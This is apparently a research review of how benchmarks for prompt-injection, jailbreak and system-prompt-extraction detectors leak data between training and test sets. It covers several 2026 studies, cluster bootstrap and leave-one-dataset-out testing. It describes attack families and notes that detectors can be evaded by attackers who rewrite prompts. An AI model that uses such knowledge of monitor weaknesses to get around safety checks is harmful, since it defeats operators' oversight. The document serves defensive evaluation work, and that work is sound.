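A base group in the main benchmark consists of an attack and its control, built from the same task with the same form of attack. Two different attacks on one task, such as sending the price list to an outside address and altering a column in it, can therefore belong to different groups. If one group goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the detector is tested on the same file and departments it was trained on.

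With the matched controls, each group contains both an attack and a harmless call on the same file, so a detector cannot infer the label just by recognizing the file. It could still learn from one group what a safe call looks like for that task and apply this to the other group.

The problem may not arise. The team started with 7,012 variants of 1,753 tasks, four per task, but the auditors reviewed 1,753 pairs, the same as the number of tasks. If the team kept only one pair per task, grouping by task and grouping by attack give the same result. If it kept more than one pair for some tasks, grouping by task alone would be safer.

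The defence against shortcuts may have a gap. While building an episode, the generator writes a short description of what the final call is meant to do. Yan and colleagues keep this description for human inspection and leave its text out of the detector's input, but they include a count of the high-risk phrases in it. In real use, there would be no such description unless the agent wrote one. The paper has no test without this count, so its influence is unknown.

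A less obvious route runs through the detector's summary of risk in the trial calls. A fixed formula calculates it:

state risk = 0.20 + 0.10 × T + 0.55 × D + 0.15 × M − 0.25 × I − 0.30 × W, limited to the range 0 to 1

T is the number of trial calls in which the tool recorded a triggered state, D is the number of problems that the agent's probes detected, M is the number of large mismatches, I is the number of times the tool returned the wrong object, and W is the number of warnings. Yan and colleagues describe the weights as constants that they did not tune on test folds, but they also write that the two negative weights reflect associations with the label in the training data.

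With five folds, these statements are hard to reconcile. Weights estimated from the four training folds in one round use labels from episodes that are tested in other rounds. A single set of weights can avoid using labels from any test fold only if it comes from data outside the cross-validation. The weights are also in some doubt because the paper's sample input has one warning and no other anomaly, for which the formula gives 0, but the sample shows 0.08.

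Any leak by this route is probably small, because five rounded numbers can't store much about individual episodes. But the summary, which the paper calls the adaptive state score, may matter to the result. Removing it from the version built on Llama 3.1 8B lowered GuardedJoint from 62.6 to 42.1, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the scores without it varied so much between folds (a standard deviation of 29.5). Re-estimating the weights in each round from that round's training folds would remove the doubt about a leak.

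Test results can also influence settings other than the threshold. Yan and colleagues tried five values of a constant that gives more weight to recent trial calls, and GuardedJoint for the Qwen3-8B version ranged from 60.2 to 67.6. Their main comparison reports the highest score. They present this as a check that the constant matters little, and don't explain how they chose the value for the main result. If they chose it by its test score, some of the 7.4-point gap between the worst and best values would be luck.

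### Questions, sessions and lookalike pages

Other benchmarks group by different units because their rows are related in other ways. In *Do Encoders Suffice*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to judge whether a language model's response is harmful. They sent 9,968 prompts to as many as 16 models, using several attack techniques, and collected 563,216 responses, or about 57 per prompt. With a random split, the training data would contain dozens of responses to every test prompt. A prompt that draws a harmful response from one model often draws one from another, so a classifier could memorize the prompts and ignore the responses.

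Jeon and colleagues therefore kept all rows with the same question text in one fold, regardless of the answering model or attack technique. They balanced the folds by label, which came from a majority vote of seven automated judges. The prompts come from 14 datasets, and the team took only samples of six because those six overlapped with the others. Since the grouping rule matches only identical text, two wordings of the same request could end up on opposite sides of the split.

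For a final test, the team used 42,899 responses to 1,400 prompts from two other benchmarks. The labels in this set apply only to the prompts, so a model's refusal to answer a harmful prompt would be labelled harmful. A classifier could get a perfect score by judging only the prompt, even though none of the prompts appeared in training. Grouping by prompt prevents a classifier from memorizing particular prompts, but it can't correct labels that describe the prompt instead of the response.

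When an attack unfolds over several messages, the whole conversation seems to be the natural unit to keep on one side of the split. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) present CRA-Bench, a benchmark for detectors of such attacks. Its first version has 600 attack conversations and 600 harmless ones on matching topics, each with eight user messages. They used 720 conversations for training, 240 for choosing the threshold and 240 for testing. Choosing the threshold on conversations that the detector did not train on is an advantage over TRUST-BENCH.

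But the conversations are not independent. A program generated them from 75 handwritten templates, and Mishra and colleagues write that all conversations in an attack family reuse the same few strings. The benchmark has three such families, each representing one way of spreading an attack over a conversation. All three occur in both the training and test sets, so their templates must too. The most common user message occurs 200 times, which is also the number of attack conversations in each family. A split by conversation therefore supports claims only about new conversations from these templates.

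Mishra and colleagues suspected that their detector, CRA-Net, had memorized the templates. They had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each one, generated a second version of the benchmark from the enlarged pool, and trained and tested again. CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, while a variant trained to ignore the attack family stayed at 0.919. They attribute the drop to CRA-Net having memorized templates in the first version.

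The comparison is less clear than that, because the training and test conversations in the second version draw on the same enlarged pool, so templates and paraphrases still appear on both sides of the split. Another variant of CRA-Net improved from 0.881 to 0.931. A simple, untrained measure of how far a conversation drifts from its opening also improved, from 0.553 to 0.616, so paraphrasing seems to have changed the difficulty of the task as well. A cleaner test would put each template and all its paraphrases on one side of the split.

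Using a separate validation set did not make the threshold suitable for ordinary conversations either. On an expanded benchmark with five attack families, the threshold chosen this way for the variant that ignores families was 0.476, and with it the detector blocked every conversation in a sample of ordinary public chats. Mishra and colleagues then used 1,000 such chats to choose a new threshold, 0.492, and reported that the detector blocked none of those 1,000.

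Reporting false alarms on the same chats used to set the threshold is threshold leakage, although the effect on this figure should be small. If a threshold is just above the highest of 1,000 scores, about one in 1,000 new chats of the same kind would score above it. The detection rates are harder to accept, because the paper lists 90% of test attacks caught at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, and raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. The 90% may be the target for the validation set rather than a test result.

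Sometimes nobody knows which rows are related, as with the phishing pages that Dalton and colleagues collected. The team discarded test pages that resembled a training page, using a filter that compares the words in the pages' code and gives rare words more weight. They also took all test pages from a later period than the training pages, since phishing campaigns change over time.

This filter would work poorly for reworded attacks, because rewording changes the words it compares. An original attack could stay in the training data while its rewrite entered the test data as if it were new. But a similarity filter is often the only option for collected data, and its results depend on how similar two pages must be before it removes one.

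Synthetic data can also be split by other units. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, used one open model to generate 12,536 records of agents at work, each set in an invented world with a user, an organization and contacts. They measured both leakage through these invented identities and repetition of templates. If the same invented company appears in many records, splitting by record would not keep it out of the test data, so splitting by company might be better.

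### Cues that every group shares

Grouping prevents a detector from recognizing a particular episode, but the detector can still recognize how the benchmark's makers write attacks. If the attack in every group has longer settings than its control, the detector learns from the training groups that long settings mean an attack, and this rule also works on the test groups. The length cue in TRUST-BENCH accounted for 0.692 of a simple classifier's feature importance, and no assignment of groups to folds would remove it. Trial records that look too clean in attacks pose the same problem, because one process generated all the groups.

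A classifier won't necessarily fail without a cue that has high importance. When Yan and colleagues removed the length feature, GuardedJoint fell by only 0.8 points, while removing the number of settings lowered it by 6.5. The two features overlap, so a classifier that loses one can partly use the other. These figures can't come from the main comparison, because the best classifier of this type scored zero there, the lowest possible score.

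CRA-Bench shows how such a cue can make a perfect score unconvincing. One of its attack families gathers harmless-looking facts about a person until together they reveal something sensitive. The attacks name fictional people, while the matching harmless conversations name historical figures such as Marie Curie. One of CRA-Net's inputs is a measure based on the names a language-processing program finds in the text, and the program finds more names in the harmless conversations.

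When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on all three families, it ranked every attack of this kind above every harmless conversation. When they trained it on the other two families, the ranking was exactly reversed. The table gives AUROC for the first version of the benchmark:

| Attack family in the test | Family also in training | Family left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Request split into harmless-looking parts | 0.959 | 0.447 |
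| Gradual pressure to comply | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facts gathered about a person | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With the fact-gathering family in training, the detector could learn that more names meant a harmless conversation. Without that family, it seems to have treated more names as a sign of risk, so the perfect score may depend on who the benchmark's makers chose to name. The lower scores show that the good results for two of the three families depend on having trained on the same family. They don't measure how much template copies had helped, because leaving out a family also removes a whole kind of attack.

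A simple classifier given only surface features can show how many attacks those features are enough to catch. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained one on AgentDrift, and it caught 55.4% of attacks overall. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, in which the agent serves the attacker from the injection to the end, but only 8.2% of partial hijacks, in which the agent soon returns to the user's task. Partial hijacks are therefore a better test of whether a new detector follows the sequence of actions, since catching 88% of full hijacks doesn't show that it does.

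To go further, a team has to change the data, for example by making attacks and controls the same length. In the price-list example, the control might be longer because its settings name a reviewer. Adding an irrelevant setting of the same length to the attack would remove the length cue without making the attack harmless.

### Counting groups instead of rows

The same relationships that cause leakage also make a test set look larger than it is. In the stress test, each profile has 46 attack episodes with five rows each, or 230 attack rows. The trained model missed 8 of the 46 rewritten attacks, or 40 of the 230 rows. The Wilson interval for the miss rate is 9% to 31% when based on episodes and 13% to 23% when based on rows, which is less than half as wide.

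The wider interval is the right one if all five rows of an episode get the same verdict, since four of them then add no information. The results point that way. All of the trained model's error rates correspond to whole numbers of episodes, which would be unlikely if verdicts within an episode varied. For less closely related rows, a standard approximation gives the effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

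Here n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per group, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. For 230 rows in groups of five, the formula gives 46 when ρ is 1 and about 77 when ρ is 0.5.

The difference can be much larger. The final test set of Jeon and colleagues has 42,899 responses to 1,400 prompts, or about 31 per prompt. If a detector made errors on 20% of the responses, treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about ±0.4 percentage points. If the detector were either right on every response to a prompt or wrong on every one, the margin would be about ±2.1 points, because the effective sample size would be the number of prompts.

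Researchers often don't know the correlation, but they can avoid estimating it by resampling whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A program draws groups at random from the test results, with replacement and with all their rows, until it has as many groups as the original test had. It then calculates the miss rate, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those rates. Drawing rows separately would break up the groups and make the range too narrow. Keeping each attack with its control also preserves any link between misses and false alarms on the same task.

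As with splitting, the unit of resampling has to match the claim. Mishra and colleagues resampled whole conversations, which correctly keeps the messages of a conversation together, and reported an interval of 0.981 to 1.000 for CRA-Net's AUROC of 0.993. That interval applies to new conversations from the same templates. The attacks that split a request into parts use only four templates for the user's messages, too few to resample for a useful estimate of performance on new templates. Generating more conversations from the same four would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve this problem, so the benchmark would need more templates.

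Resampling groups also leaves out the variation that comes from training. The strongest version of VISTA-Guard made no errors in two of its five folds. If half of the 1,970 episodes were attacks and the folds were equal in size, its overall error rates imply about 18 errors per fold. Even if errors always came in pairs, one on an attack and one on its control, a fold would have no errors by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The folds must therefore differ in some way that resampling the pooled verdicts wouldn't show. Some training runs may have gone better than others, which Yan and colleagues could check by training again on the same folds with different random seeds.

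## The same detector under different split rules

A grouped split usually gives a lower score than a random one. The difference measures leakage only if nothing else changes, so the most useful studies test the same detector on the same data under both split rules. Few studies do exactly this, but several come close.

### Copied code in a benchmark of hardcoded secrets

Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, studied models that search source code for secrets, such as passwords and access keys that programmers left there. This problem differs from detecting attacks on language models, but the study is useful here because its data contain so many copies that the effect of a lenient split is easy to see.

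The benchmark, SecretBench, comes from GitHub, where the same code often appears in many places. Soltaniani and Ghafari compared the 200 characters before and after each candidate secret. Of 97,479 samples, 69.3% had exactly the same surrounding text as another sample, 8.7% were near-duplicates, and 22.0% were unique.

The experiments used a subset of 23,352 samples in seven programming languages, of which 3,134 were real secrets. Of the 23,352 samples, 13,779 share only 653 distinct texts, so each of these texts occurs about 21 times on average. If these duplicated samples are split into five folds at random, nearly every one has an exact copy in the training data.

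Soltaniani and Ghafari trained four models. The simplest was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The second was an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order. The other two used GraphCodeBERT, a language model already trained on code. In one version they retrained the whole model, and in the other they froze it and trained only a small classifier on its output.

The first test used all samples. The second kept one copy of each repeated text, so near-duplicates remained but exact copies did not. The third tested only on unique samples. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing:

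MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of secrets found, FN the number missed, FP the number of harmless strings flagged and TN the number correctly ignored.

| Model | MCC, all samples | MCC, no exact copies | MCC, unique test samples | Secrets missed, first / last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2% / 8% |
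| GraphCodeBERT, frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 7% / 20% |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 6% / 21% |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 14% / 44% |

Soltaniani and Ghafari consider the fully retrained GraphCodeBERT robust because its MCC fell by only about 7%. But it missed four times as many secrets in the last test as in the first. The lenient split also understated the differences between the models. The random forest was 0.08 behind the best model with all samples and 0.25 behind with only unique samples.

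In the civil-war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected, leakage favoured the complex models. Here it inflated the random forest's results the most, so it is hard to guess in advance which detector a leak will help.

Leakage may not explain all of the drop. Removing copies also changes the test, because a text that had counted 21 times now counts once. In the last test, the training data contained all the duplicated code, and the test data contained only code that nobody had copied, which may be harder to judge for other reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep the test samples fixed and train each model twice, once with copies of them in the training data and once without.

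### Changing only the grouping

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, come closer to this for attacks on language models. They ran one detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks under two splits, one by row and one that keeps near-duplicates together. The model, its features and the rule for choosing thresholds stayed the same. They call the difference in F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, the leakage premium:

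leakage premium = F1 with the row split − F1 with the grouped split

In an earlier version of their test, the grouped split ignored the labels, so some folds had a larger share of attacks than others. The premium therefore mixed the effect of leakage with the effect of uneven folds. The current version balances the labels under both split rules.

The premium can still be too low. Goehausen and Sousa link two prompts if at least about 80% of their five-character sequences overlap, and they acknowledge that this rule would miss thorough paraphrases, which could still leak between training and test data. They use the grouped run only as a diagnostic, and their headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the row split.

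One of their other checks can't detect leakage. They shuffle the true labels, compare the detector's existing predictions with the shuffled labels, and take a chance-level result as evidence that no leak occurred. Predictions will match shuffled labels only by chance whether or not the detector memorized anything. A control that could find copies would give all versions of an item the same random label and then retrain the detector. Because the labels would be random, the detector could score above chance only by recognizing versions of items it had seen in training.

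### New content and new attack templates

In some datasets, a row doesn't belong to a single base group. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that try to make a language model reveal confidential text, such as its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). The dataset pairs 212 system prompts with 83 attack templates, so two rows can share either or both. If a split separates only the system prompts, the same templates appear in both the training and test data. If it keeps together all rows that share a system prompt or a template, nearly the whole dataset becomes one group.

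Zhang and colleagues solved this by setting aside 30% of the system prompts and 30% of the templates before dividing the rows. That gave them four tests: new pairings of familiar system prompts and templates, new system prompts only, new templates only, and both new.

Their detector, LeakGauge, adds a sentence to the input announcing that the model will reveal its system prompt. It then reads how probable the model finds each token (a word or part of a word) of that sentence, before the model writes any reply. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score. Zhang and colleagues compared this with two variants. One adds the opening of the confidential text instead, and the other adds nothing and uses the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. Averaged over eleven language models, the AUROC values for attacks on system prompts were:

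| Test data | Sentence about leaking | Opening of the confidential text | Last 20 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs of familiar parts | 0.983 | 0.934 | 0.974 |
| New system prompts | 0.977 | 0.916 | 0.971 |
| New templates | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.764 |
| Both new | 0.966 | 0.894 | 0.753 |

On average, every variant's score dropped more on new templates than on new system prompts. The variant that reads only the input dropped 21 points on new templates and 0.3 on new system prompts. It scored clearly higher than the variant that uses the confidential text when the test attacks were built from parts seen in training, but much lower on new templates. Splitting by system prompt would not have revealed this weakness, even though it is a grouped split and looks strict. This is another reason to test reworded attacks with a rewriter that is absent from training.

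The main version of LeakGauge scored less than two points lower on the hardest test than on the easiest. However, its harmless inputs were questions from a public question-answering dataset. Innocent requests to repeat or translate a passage would be a more demanding control.

A stricter split rule can still produce a higher score if its test items are easier. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues trained LeakGauge on one collection of attacks and tested it on another. The AUROC was 0.996, compared with 0.975 for the same language model when both system prompts and templates were new. A new collection should be at least as unfamiliar as new templates from the collection used in training, so these test items were probably easier. The difference between scores under two split rules measures leakage only when the test items are about equally difficult.

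A related study, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), found almost no drop in performance when a detector called AdvGuard was tested on attack families left out of its training data. Each test left out one of four families. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks from the left-out families on average and raised no false alarms. Each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

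The attacks in this test came from families that were not in the training data, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool. A detector that had learned to recognize prompts from that pool and block everything else would also get a nearly perfect score. The result may reflect an ability to recognize new attack families, but showing this would require a test with harmless prompts from another source.

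### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security firm Zenity, left entire datasets out of training so that both the malicious and the harmless test prompts would be new to the detector. The study combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary harmless text.

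The detectors are linear probes on a language model's activations. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. In the main experiment, Fomin took 4,096 of them from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at the end of the user's message. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

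Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. Such a simple detector is quick to retrain, which matters because leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) requires a new detector for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for LODO, leaving 17.

With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.996. Official test sets, which six of the datasets provide, gave 0.997. Under LODO it was 0.912. An official test set was therefore no stricter than a random split, because its prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. Three other models showed the same pattern:

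| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation made the four look almost identical, although two of them did far worse on unfamiliar datasets.

For the datasets with official test sets, Fomin also compared accuracy:

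| Dataset | Official test set | LODO | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The detector's miss rate on mosscap, which contains only attacks, rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. Its false-alarm rate on enron, which contains only harmless emails, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and the deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences between drops mean little.

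The pooled AUC also needs careful interpretation, because under LODO a different probe scores each dataset and the pooled figure compares scores across all of them. A probe that generally gives lower scores can rank its own prompts well and still reduce the pooled AUC. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, which is some evidence of this effect. A frozen threshold therefore explains part of the loss on some datasets, but not the drop on jayavibhav, where the best threshold would have raised F1 by less than one point.

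### Dataset identity as a shortcut

According to Fomin, the gap arises because a probe can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so in these 11 the dataset alone determines the label.

A detector that used only this shortcut, scoring each prompt by its dataset's share of attacks, would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly and reach an AUC of about 0.974, given the dataset sizes and attack shares that Fomin lists. A cross-validated AUC above 0.97 on this collection is therefore possible without any ability to tell an attack from a harmless prompt within a dataset. Under LODO, the same detector would have no basis for a score, because the dataset would be new.

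The information needed for the shortcut is easy to find in the activations. Fomin trained a classifier to name a prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time using features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the activations, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest one about 14%.

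This shows only that a probe could use the shortcut. Datasets about different subjects should be easy to tell apart, but a detector might not use the differences between them.

To look for evidence of use, Fomin examined individual weights. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, in this case 131,072, of which only a few dozen are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognizable concept, such as role play. Fomin trained a probe on these features with all datasets, then retrained it with each dataset left out, and calculated how much of each feature's weight survived in the worst case:

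rⱼ = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ(without i) / wⱼ(with all)

If a feature has a weight of 4.0 with all datasets and its lowest weight with one left out is 3.6, its retention is 0.9. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.12, retention is 0.03, even if leaving out any of the others barely changes it. A negative value means that the feature switched from counting towards an attack to counting against one, or the reverse.

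Fomin treats features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B (28%), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma 3 27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have looked like good attack features in a simple check. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was missing.

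However, a useful feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a feature that correctly recognizes such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. The formula can't distinguish this feature from one that recognizes the dataset's formatting.

Fomin then removed the 14 features, and the average AUC on the datasets with both attacks and harmless prompts fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

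### Seven remedies that did not work

If dataset identity were a separate signal, a researcher could remove it and keep the rest. Fomin tried seven methods, six on Llama 3.1 8B and the last one on Gemma 3 27B. The changes under LODO, apparently in accuracy, were:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
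| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give attacks and harmless prompts equal weight | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these changes in accuracy is large, though they aren't directly comparable with an 8.4-point gap in AUC. Fomin also says the search for good settings was not exhaustive, especially for the first method, whose results varied considerably between runs.

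The second method lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on average. Removing 16 random directions instead changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. The effects on single datasets were much larger. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks in tool outputs.

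All seven may have failed for a simpler reason. They change how a probe uses the existing prompts, but none adds harmless prompts in the format of an attack dataset. Every InjecAgent example contains both a tool call and an attack, and none of the purely harmless datasets has tool calls. Reweighting these data therefore can't teach a probe what a harmless tool call looks like, but adding matched controls (harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks) could.

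The InjecAgent results fit this explanation. When the dataset was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, one probe caught 28.7%, while another that used sparse features from the same layer caught all of them. Since the dataset has no harmless examples, a probe that blocked every tool call would also score 100%.

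### Leakage and real differences between datasets

The LODO gap can't be attributed entirely to leakage. Leaving a dataset out of training removes its topic, format and writing style all at once. It may also remove a whole kind of attack, and it changes the balance between attacks and harmless prompts. BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, supplies about 29% of all the attacks, so leaving it out removes a large part of the training data. The datasets also define attacks differently. Some label harmful questions as malicious and others label attempts to override instructions, so a lower score on a left-out dataset may partly reflect a different labelling rule.

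Fomin's further analyses separate some of these causes. The first considers only datasets that contain both classes, where knowing which dataset a prompt came from isn't enough to know its label. Excluding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, the gap between cross-validation and LODO averaged 12.5 points on the remaining five, so the gap isn't confined to single-class datasets. But these datasets also differ in topic and format, and the training data still include the single-class ones, so a probe may misclassify a harmless prompt because it resembles a dataset of attacks.

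The figure is somewhat uncertain. Fomin reports an average gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which is larger than any single gap the main results allow. In those results, the probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly under LODO, so the gap on BIPIA could be at most 36.9 points, and none of the other five gaps exceeded 22.2. The 41.1-point average probably came from a different version of the probe, such as one from an earlier layer, where accuracy on BIPIA was far lower.

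Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts in datasets with only harmless prompts. LODO doesn't remove these duplicates, since a prompt from the held-out dataset can have a copy in one that remains. The duplicates make LODO slightly too easy, so removing them would probably widen the gap, as Fomin also expects.

The audit compared different datasets with each other, but cross-validation mainly leaks copies within the same dataset, and there could be many of these. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, counts 250 attack strings in BIPIA and 62 in InjecAgent. If Fomin's prompts use the same strings, each BIPIA string occurs about 57 times on average and each InjecAgent string about 17 times. A random split would put nearly all of these strings in both the training and test data. A third run could keep all copies of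 a string on the same side of the split, with every dataset still in training. This would show how much of the gap comes from the copies and how much from testing on a new dataset.

Liu's results on a released detector, PIGuard, suggest that having seen the attack strings in training matters less than having seen the format around them. PIGuard's training data include full BIPIA inputs with many of the benchmark's attack strings. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 97.9% of BIPIA attacks overall and 95.1% of those whose strings were not in its training data.

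Liu then tested PIGuard on InjecAgent strings inside the outputs of a simulated shop's tools. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 strings, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those strings and 55.8% of the attacks that used the other nine. Nine strings are too few to rule out a modest benefit from training on the same strings, but that training clearly didn't make detection reliable in a new format.

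Fomin's third analysis left out entire categories of attack instead of single datasets. If a probe learned general features of, say, indirect injection, then other datasets with such attacks should help it on the missing one, and removing them as well should hurt. The accuracies were:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
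| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Only the harmful-request category gave the expected result. Its two datasets are very similar, and training on one evidently helps with the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the related datasets contributed about one point. Accuracy on LLMail even rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out of training. The probe apparently learned little from one injection dataset that helped on another, although both contain the same kind of attack.

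That result is the best evidence for Fomin's view that the probes learn datasets more than attacks. It also limits what LODO can measure, because the size of the gap depends on which datasets a researcher combines. If several were built the same way, leaving one out is a mild test, and the gap will understate the performance loss in real use.

Fomin also warns that LODO does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. The datasets existed before Fomin trained the probes, so nobody had written the attacks in them to evade those probes. A probe with a small LODO gap could still miss most attacks from someone who rewrites each one until it passes.

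## Published benchmark prompts against new material

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires control over the training data, which someone who downloads a finished detector doesn't have. They seldom even know what it was trained on. Liu audited released prompt-injection detectors and found enough published training data to check only two. The documentation for the others at most named the data sources. Liu checked PIGuard by searching its training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack, which finds copies but not reworded versions.

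Without the training data, an outsider can't build a grouped split, but can test the detector on material it is unlikely to have seen, either newly written or from a source its makers probably didn't use. Such material stops being new once it is public because later models can train on it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out for coding benchmarks.

A lower score on new material suggests memorization only if the old and new material test the same task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI-v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, and treats this as evidence of memorization. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, while ProtectAI-v2 is meant to detect injections. A detector that had memorized nothing could also score zero, because the prompts contain no injections.

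### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3% (95% interval 83.4–87.1%), ahead of WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B at 81.0%.

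Of these prompts, 1,300 came from published collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Many present a request as professional work, with 47 framed as research and 28 as corporate business. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to succeed.

The paper compares accuracy on two sets with different proportions of harmless prompts, which make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A detector that allowed every prompt would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of almost 32 points with no change in its behaviour.

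The share of harmful prompts caught is a fairer comparison. The paper doesn't report it for each set, but its other accuracy figures narrow it to a small range. The ranges below allow for any number of correct verdicts on the ten new harmless prompts:

| Model | Accuracy, public / new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
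| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% / 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% / 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% / 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% / 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

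Llama Guard 3 8B was 26 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its drop comes from the mix of prompts. The three leading models were much worse at catching harmful prompts in the new set. Qwen3Guard-8B caught nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones.

Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which had the smallest drop, may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. But a small drop is no advantage if the detector was poor to begin with. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught about as many of the new prompts and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 34% for the smaller model.

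Some of the errors may have been unreadable outputs rather than wrong verdicts. Young reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed only 12.5%. For the remaining 38%, Young's program probably couldn't find a verdict in the output, since this model sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. A system that blocks whenever the verdict is unreadable would stop many of those prompts.

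### Memorized, harder or simply different

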